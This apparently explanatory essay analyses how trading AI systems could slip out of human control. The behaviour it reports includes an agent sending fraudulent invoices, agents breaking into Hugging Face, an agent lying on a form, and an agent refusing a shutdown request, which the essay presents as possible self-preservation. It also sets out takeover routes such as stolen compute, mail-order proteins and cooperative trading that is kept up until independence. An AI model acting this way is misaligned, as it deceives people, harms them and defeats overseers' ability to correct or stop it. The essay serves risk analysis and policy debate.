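The agents also could not use their profits to improve themselves. Andon Labs' agents got better mainly because AI companies trained new models and Andon Labs gave the agents better tools. A more informative experiment would let an agent pay its own compute bill and choose whether to spend the surplus on more compute, human advice or tools of its own. Researchers could then vary the price of human help and see when the agent stopped buying it. The experiment would need strict limits because, as Anthropic warns, more autonomous AIs might have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

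The results may also understate what agents could earn. Anthropic didn't train a model specifically to run a shop, and it suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training that made the model eager to please. Training a model on thousands of simulated businesses might make it a much tougher shopkeeper.

A tougher agent might also be less honest. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. The invoices totalled $12,431, and the startup cancelled them immediately. The model had no customers and had been instructed to make as much money as possible, but nobody had told it to commit fraud. AI agents have also obtained resources without permission on a larger scale, as METR found in its August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform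 for sharing AI models.

Refusals are harder to interpret. During *Fortune*'s test, a journalist asked the purchasing agent to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Petersson suggested that the agent might have a self-preservation instinct. But it had also rejected a letter forged to look as if it came from the hotel, and it had no obvious reason to let one customer close the business. A similar request from Andon Labs, which owned the business, would have been a better test.

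## Scenarios: what trade or self-sufficiency would mean for speed and human control

Andon Labs can close its agents' businesses at any time because it holds the leases and the bank accounts. Whether people would have similar control over a self-improving AI depends on how the AI gets its inputs. A single system might outgrow everyone else, or many AIs might improve together by exchanging what they learn. An AI might also run production through human workers, or companies might automate until they trade mostly with one another.

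### One system pulls ahead

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes an extremely local takeoff. A few competing projects keep most of their research secret. One of them discovers a basic improvement in its algorithms that lets its AI keep improving itself, and the AI can spread onto more hardware while pursuing a single set of goals. The nearest competitor may be only seven days behind, but the AI's abilities grow fastest near the end, so a week is enough for it to develop technology that can shut its competitors down.

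This AI buys from humans only briefly. It gets more computing power by buying or stealing access to other people's machines. Later it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories, after which it no longer needs suppliers.

Yudkowsky illustrates how fast such a process could go with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. Without them the average was only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If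 the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Similar arithmetic applies to an AI with suppliers, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 0.95 further improvements that the AI can make immediately, and another 0.1 that need chips with a six-month delivery time. The total is above 1, so the AI keeps improving, but only as fast as the chips arrive. If the immediate part rises to 1.05, the AI can improve faster and faster without waiting for chips, even if it still orders them. A fairly small gain in ability could therefore end the suppliers' influence over how fast the AI improves.

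While the AI is improving only its software, outsiders might see only a data centre using its normal amount of electricity. The people who run the data centre could easily stop the AI then, but they would have to realise that they should. Once the AI has its own factories and defences, they would have almost no bargaining power.

Human control would then depend mostly on what the leading project did beforehand. Yudkowsky notes that a careful project might require its AI to prove that each change to itself is safe, which would put the project at a serious disadvantage against less careful rivals. A careful project would therefore need to start with a large lead.

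### Many AIs improve together

The other extreme is a global takeoff, in which progress is spread across an economy of AIs. Many projects have designs similar enough for their AIs to exchange improvements. Each AI gets most of its improvements from others, and those that fall behind can catch up easily, so by the time one project has solved 90% of a hard problem, another has solved 88%.

The AI industry of 2026 looks more like this scenario than like a local takeoff, since rival laboratories can learn a great deal from each other's models. Yudkowsky still expected one system to pull ahead, but suggested the two outcomes might be close enough that policy could determine which one occurs.

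A global takeoff could still be extremely fast. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which the world economy doubles every one to twelve months. At the fastest of these rates, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The speed would depend on how quickly discoveries spread and how quickly industry could expand to use them. The growth would be hard to miss, and people would have some chance to react, but nobody would control it. A government that wanted to slow it down would have to deal with thousands of AIs and their owners.

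As Yudkowsky pointed out, people could also be left out of this exchange because they can't install the improvements that AIs sell one another. People would keep their bargaining power until AIs had replaced or acquired enough of the land, power stations and chips that people own.

Yudkowsky sees one advantage for people in a global takeoff. If even one AI in a million cared about humans, and the AIs divided the universe equally, a millionth of the universe would go to purposes that people value, which is an enormous amount. In a local takeoff, people would get nothing unless the one winner cared about them. The advantage of a global takeoff requires the other AIs to leave that share alone, but it doesn't depend on trade with people.

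### An AI that works through people

An AI could expand production long before it had good robots by directing people, such as Cotra's workers with cameras and earpieces. Suppose a factory normally takes 12 months to design and 24 to build. An AI that designs it almost instantly saves about a year. If it also halves the construction time by preventing mistakes and keeping every crew busy, the factory takes about 12 months instead of 36. Further gains are harder because workers have to sleep and concrete has to set. The AI would also have to recruit more people as production grew, and other employers would compete for them.

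In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a robot economy grows out of human industry. The leading AI company buys car factories and converts them to make robots, aiming for a million a month during 2028. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, when it no longer needs human workers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, uses the scenario as one of its two example forecasts. Manufacturers shipped a little over 4,000 humanoid robots a month in the first nine months of 2026, so a million robots of all kinds a month would be a huge increase. But converting existing factories is much faster than building an industry from nothing, and the AI can pay for it by ordinary means.

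An operation with 100,000 workers would be easy to notice, because it would have payrolls, building sites and lorries, but its purpose might be much harder to discover. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriching uranium for the atomic bomb, and very few of them knew what the work was for. An AI could also give each person a task that made sense by itself.

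The workers could still strike, but an AI that spoke to each of them all day would probably know who was unhappy and could offer them more money. It could also discourage workers from organising, since it would control the equipment they used to communicate at work. Some workers would be building the robots that would replace them, so their bargaining power would fall as the work progressed.

### Companies that mostly trade with each other

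In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, its workers and eventually its chief executive with machines, each time because the machines are more profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, its batteries power lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and no person wants anything it makes.

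In his simplest example, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes ten tons of steel to build and produces twelve tons before it wears out, the companies can expand by 20% with every generation of robots, without human customers. If it produces only nine tons, they shrink unless somebody else buys from them or supplies them. A real version would also have to include energy, spare parts and chips, which makes self-sufficiency much harder.

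Alexander thinks such a loop would form only by accident. The first companies exist to sell things to people, later ones sell to those companies, and human investors have no reason to pay for a loop that serves nobody. As an example of an accident, he mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Small errors could also accumulate along a supply chain. If each company serves its customer's needs 99% as well as it should, a company a hundred steps from any human customer serves human needs only about 37% as well as it should.

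The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story, the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities. New manufacturers use robots to make almost anything. Together these companies can soon operate without outside suppliers, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

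At first the public does very well, because the companies sell plenty of cheap goods. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies, whose sites are widespread and well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

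Critch tells the story in several versions to show that it doesn't depend on who does what. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Competition drives every version, so shutting down one company would achieve little because another would take its place. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving each AI better goals.

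However, the disaster requires companies with slightly wrong goals as well as competition. A fully automated company that really served its shareholders could make deals just as quickly, but it would spend its profits on what they wanted, which presumably includes having enough oxygen to breathe. In the story, the wrong goals come from software that learned whatever made businesses productive. Ely and Szentes's model suggests that this is possible, since buyers in it fail to penalise small departures from what people want.

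The Production Web would therefore be a very visible success. Mines and factories would limit its speed more than negotiations would. People would formally control it as voters and shareholders, but they would have to give up more and more to use that control.

| Scenario | What limits its speed | What outsiders could see | People's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system pulls ahead | Software research, then its first physical inputs | Very little until it builds or seizes equipment | Strong at first, then almost none |
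| Many AIs improve together | The spread of discoveries and the growth of industry | Rapid growth and a great deal of trade | Lasts while AIs need human property |
| An AI works through people | Construction, recruitment and training | Large sites and workforces, but perhaps not their purpose | Strong if workers act together, until robots replace them |
| Companies trade with each other | The growth of mines, factories and power stations | Cheap goods, but not the companies' real aims | Legal control that becomes expensive to use |

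One scenario could also lead to another. An AI might begin by directing human workers and then build robots that let it pull ahead alone.

### Whether suppliers would notice

An AI in any of these scenarios might buy from people for a while, and they might be able to control it during that time. In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that an AI would find it harder to build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing if manufacturing were less local.

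Yudkowsky answered that an AI with even partly superhuman social skills could find good excuses or bribes for nearly anything it wanted to do. Most laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers, so he doubted that one more order would raise an alarm. Hanson replied that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky disagreed, because ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general factories that can copy themselves. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

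Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about how many orders the AI would have to place. Suppose each order has a 1% chance of making someone suspicious, independently of the others. An AI that places one order will almost certainly avoid suspicion, but one that orders the 300 inputs of a chip factory has about a 95% chance of arousing it at least once. If better excuses reduce the risk to 0.1% per order, the total is still about 26%. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary industry than for Yudkowsky's biological shortcut, though nobody knows how to take that shortcut.

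An AI that runs a real business may not need excuses for its purchases, though. AI companies already order enormous numbers of chips, so one more order for a data centre would be normal. Suppliers would know what the AI was buying but not what it planned to do later.

### Points of leverage in 2026

Even suppliers who notice something can help only if they are able and willing to refuse to sell. Chips are the most obvious place to try refusing, since a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

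*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* proposes one way to use this position. Countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would supply chips to the United States in return for access to its best AI. They would need a credible alternative if the United States refused, which in practice means selling to China. Critics replied that encouraging these countries to play both sides could lead to chaos. The plan also shows that countries may use their leverage to get more AI rather than to demand limits on what the AI does.

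Stopping chip sales would keep an AI from growing but would shut it down only slowly. If a fifth of its chips failed every year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have about half of them after three years. Cutting off its electricity would shut it down at once, unless it had its own generators.

The US government has begun to control access to chips as well as their sale. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. One of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited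 in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Remote access therefore seems to matter a great deal for speed. But the rule covers Chinese companies, so it wouldn't stop an AI that rented chips through a business in another country.

A cloud company could refuse to serve an AI only if it knew who its customer was. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Even a strict check of this kind would miss an AI that used a domestic company with real human directors. A form that applicants fill in themselves would be weaker still, because an agent can lie on it, as Gemini 4 Neon did about a date of birth.

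Banks can freeze accounts, which makes payments another possible point of control. Digital currencies weaken this control to different degrees. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but Bitcoin has no issuer. Alexander imagines a ride-sharing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and uses a little of it to reward whoever provides its computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would also have to arrest every driver and passenger. Such a program would still need a bank to buy a turbine from a manufacturer that accepted only dollars. In the Production Web, all the suppliers accept digital currency, which removes this obstacle.

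Refusing to sell also works only if nearly every supplier refuses. If ten companies sell the same input, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing a suspicious AI, there is a 65% chance that at least one will sell. With a single supplier, the chance is 10%. People therefore have the most leverage over inputs with very few producers, which an AI would also have the most reason to replace.

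### How control can disappear while trade continues

Suppliers have less power over a customer that can replace them quickly. Suppose an AI would lose half its output if its human suppliers cut it off, until it found replacements. If finding them took 36 months, the AI would lose 18 months' worth of output. If it had already found other sellers and opened a few factories of its own, it might need only a month to replace the lost supplies, and would lose half a month's worth of output.

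In the meantime, the AI might have increased its purchases tenfold because human suppliers were still slightly cheaper. Trade statistics would make it look more dependent than ever, but a baker has no power over even a daily customer who can go to another bakery across the road. Comparative advantage explains why the AI keeps buying, but it doesn't give the sellers any say in what the AI does with the goods.

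People may also become less willing to use the power they have left. Switching AI off is inconvenient when it first enters an economy, but could kill many people once it runs the hospitals and food supply. In one version of the Production Web, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Suppliers are therefore in the strongest position early on, when an AI looks least threatening. The plan for the middle powers argues that countries also have less to bargain with the longer they wait.

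People could not tell from an AI's behaviour when to act, because an AI that planned to become independent would have every reason to trade cooperatively until it succeeded.

### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

A different approach is to make peaceful trade worth more to an AI than conflict, even if people can no longer force it to behave. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which companies already have.

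They argue that current law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI's payoffs might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 5 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 8 | 2 |

Attacking gives the AI a payoff of 8 instead of 5 if humans are peaceful, and 2 instead of 0 if humans attack. Humans face the same choice, because an AI that owns nothing and has no rights can't give them a reliable reason to leave it running.

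Mutual promises wouldn't solve this, because either side could break them when it mattered. *Beyond Control*, a LessWrong summary of the argument, describes a peace based only on promises as extremely fragile, since a slight change in the balance of power could end it. Trade gives both sides something to lose. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 0.5 units a year to the AI, and it values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. Future trade is then worth 5 units in total, which brings the value of peace to 10, more than the 8 it would get by attacking. If the same is true for people, neither side wants to attack first.

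Each side still has to expect peace from the other, because an AI that expects an attack gets 2 by fighting and 0 by waiting. Courts could help by making contracts believable, and a series of small deals would let the two sides build trust. In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to other powerful nonhuman entities, such as companies and states.

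### Objections to AI rights

The proposal works only while the AI gains enough from trade with people. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 0.3 units a year to prevent an attack. If the AI becomes so capable that it gains only 0.1 units a year from trade, peace is worth 6 units and attacking is again the better choice. In Restrepo's model, human work becomes a tiny part of a growing AI economy, so this shift could happen even if the total value of human work never fell. A much stronger AI may also have more to gain by attacking.

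Property rights would also make it easier for an AI to stop needing people. Suppliers would be more willing to build specialised machines for a customer they could sue, and the AI could legally buy mines, power stations and robot factories. Lawmakers might limit this by letting AIs own money and chips but not all the stages of chip production. The United States' restrictions on foreign ownership of its airlines offer some precedent. An AI could try to get around such limits through human partners, as companies sometimes do.

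*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights and the compute they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligent AI would stay loyal after getting these rights because AIs would also want protection from one another. This resembles Hanson's argument for property rights, and Yudkowsky's reply that AIs might protect each other's property and still exclude people applies here too. The proposal would also remove one of the few immediate means of human control, because the owner of a data centre could no longer simply switch the AI off.

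*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AIs can have rights and still be subject to an off-switch. Legal systems already balance conflicting human rights, and the police can arrest a suspect even though people have a right to liberty. The paper argues that shutting down an AI under such a system would be at least as safe and feasible as when AIs have no rights, and that an AI that cooperates is easier to deal with than one that resists. That is plausible for an AI that expects a fair hearing. But an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do almost two years of thinking during a week-long hearing, so the authorities would probably have to switch it off before holding the hearing.

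On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV objected to AI rights for a different reason, which is that personhood could obscure developers' responsibility for what their AI agents do. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he warned against giving AI agents rights or legal personhood and said their developers must clearly bear this responsibility.

Suppose an AI with $1 million causes $100 million of damage. If only the AI is liable, its victims lose $99 million and the company that built it pays nothing. The law could keep the developer liable or require the AI to carry insurance. But a developer that has to pay for any damage its AI causes will want to control the AI closely. That could conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends on the AI being able to make its own agreements and keep what it earns. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib,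 also discusses whether companies could profit from AIs with such rights.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes personhood as a bundle of obligations and a tool for settling disputes between people. On that view, lawmakers could make an AI answerable for its debts without giving it a right to keep running. This would meet part of the Pope's objection if the developer also remained responsible. But the fewer rights lawmakers grant an AI, the less it would lose by breaking the peace.
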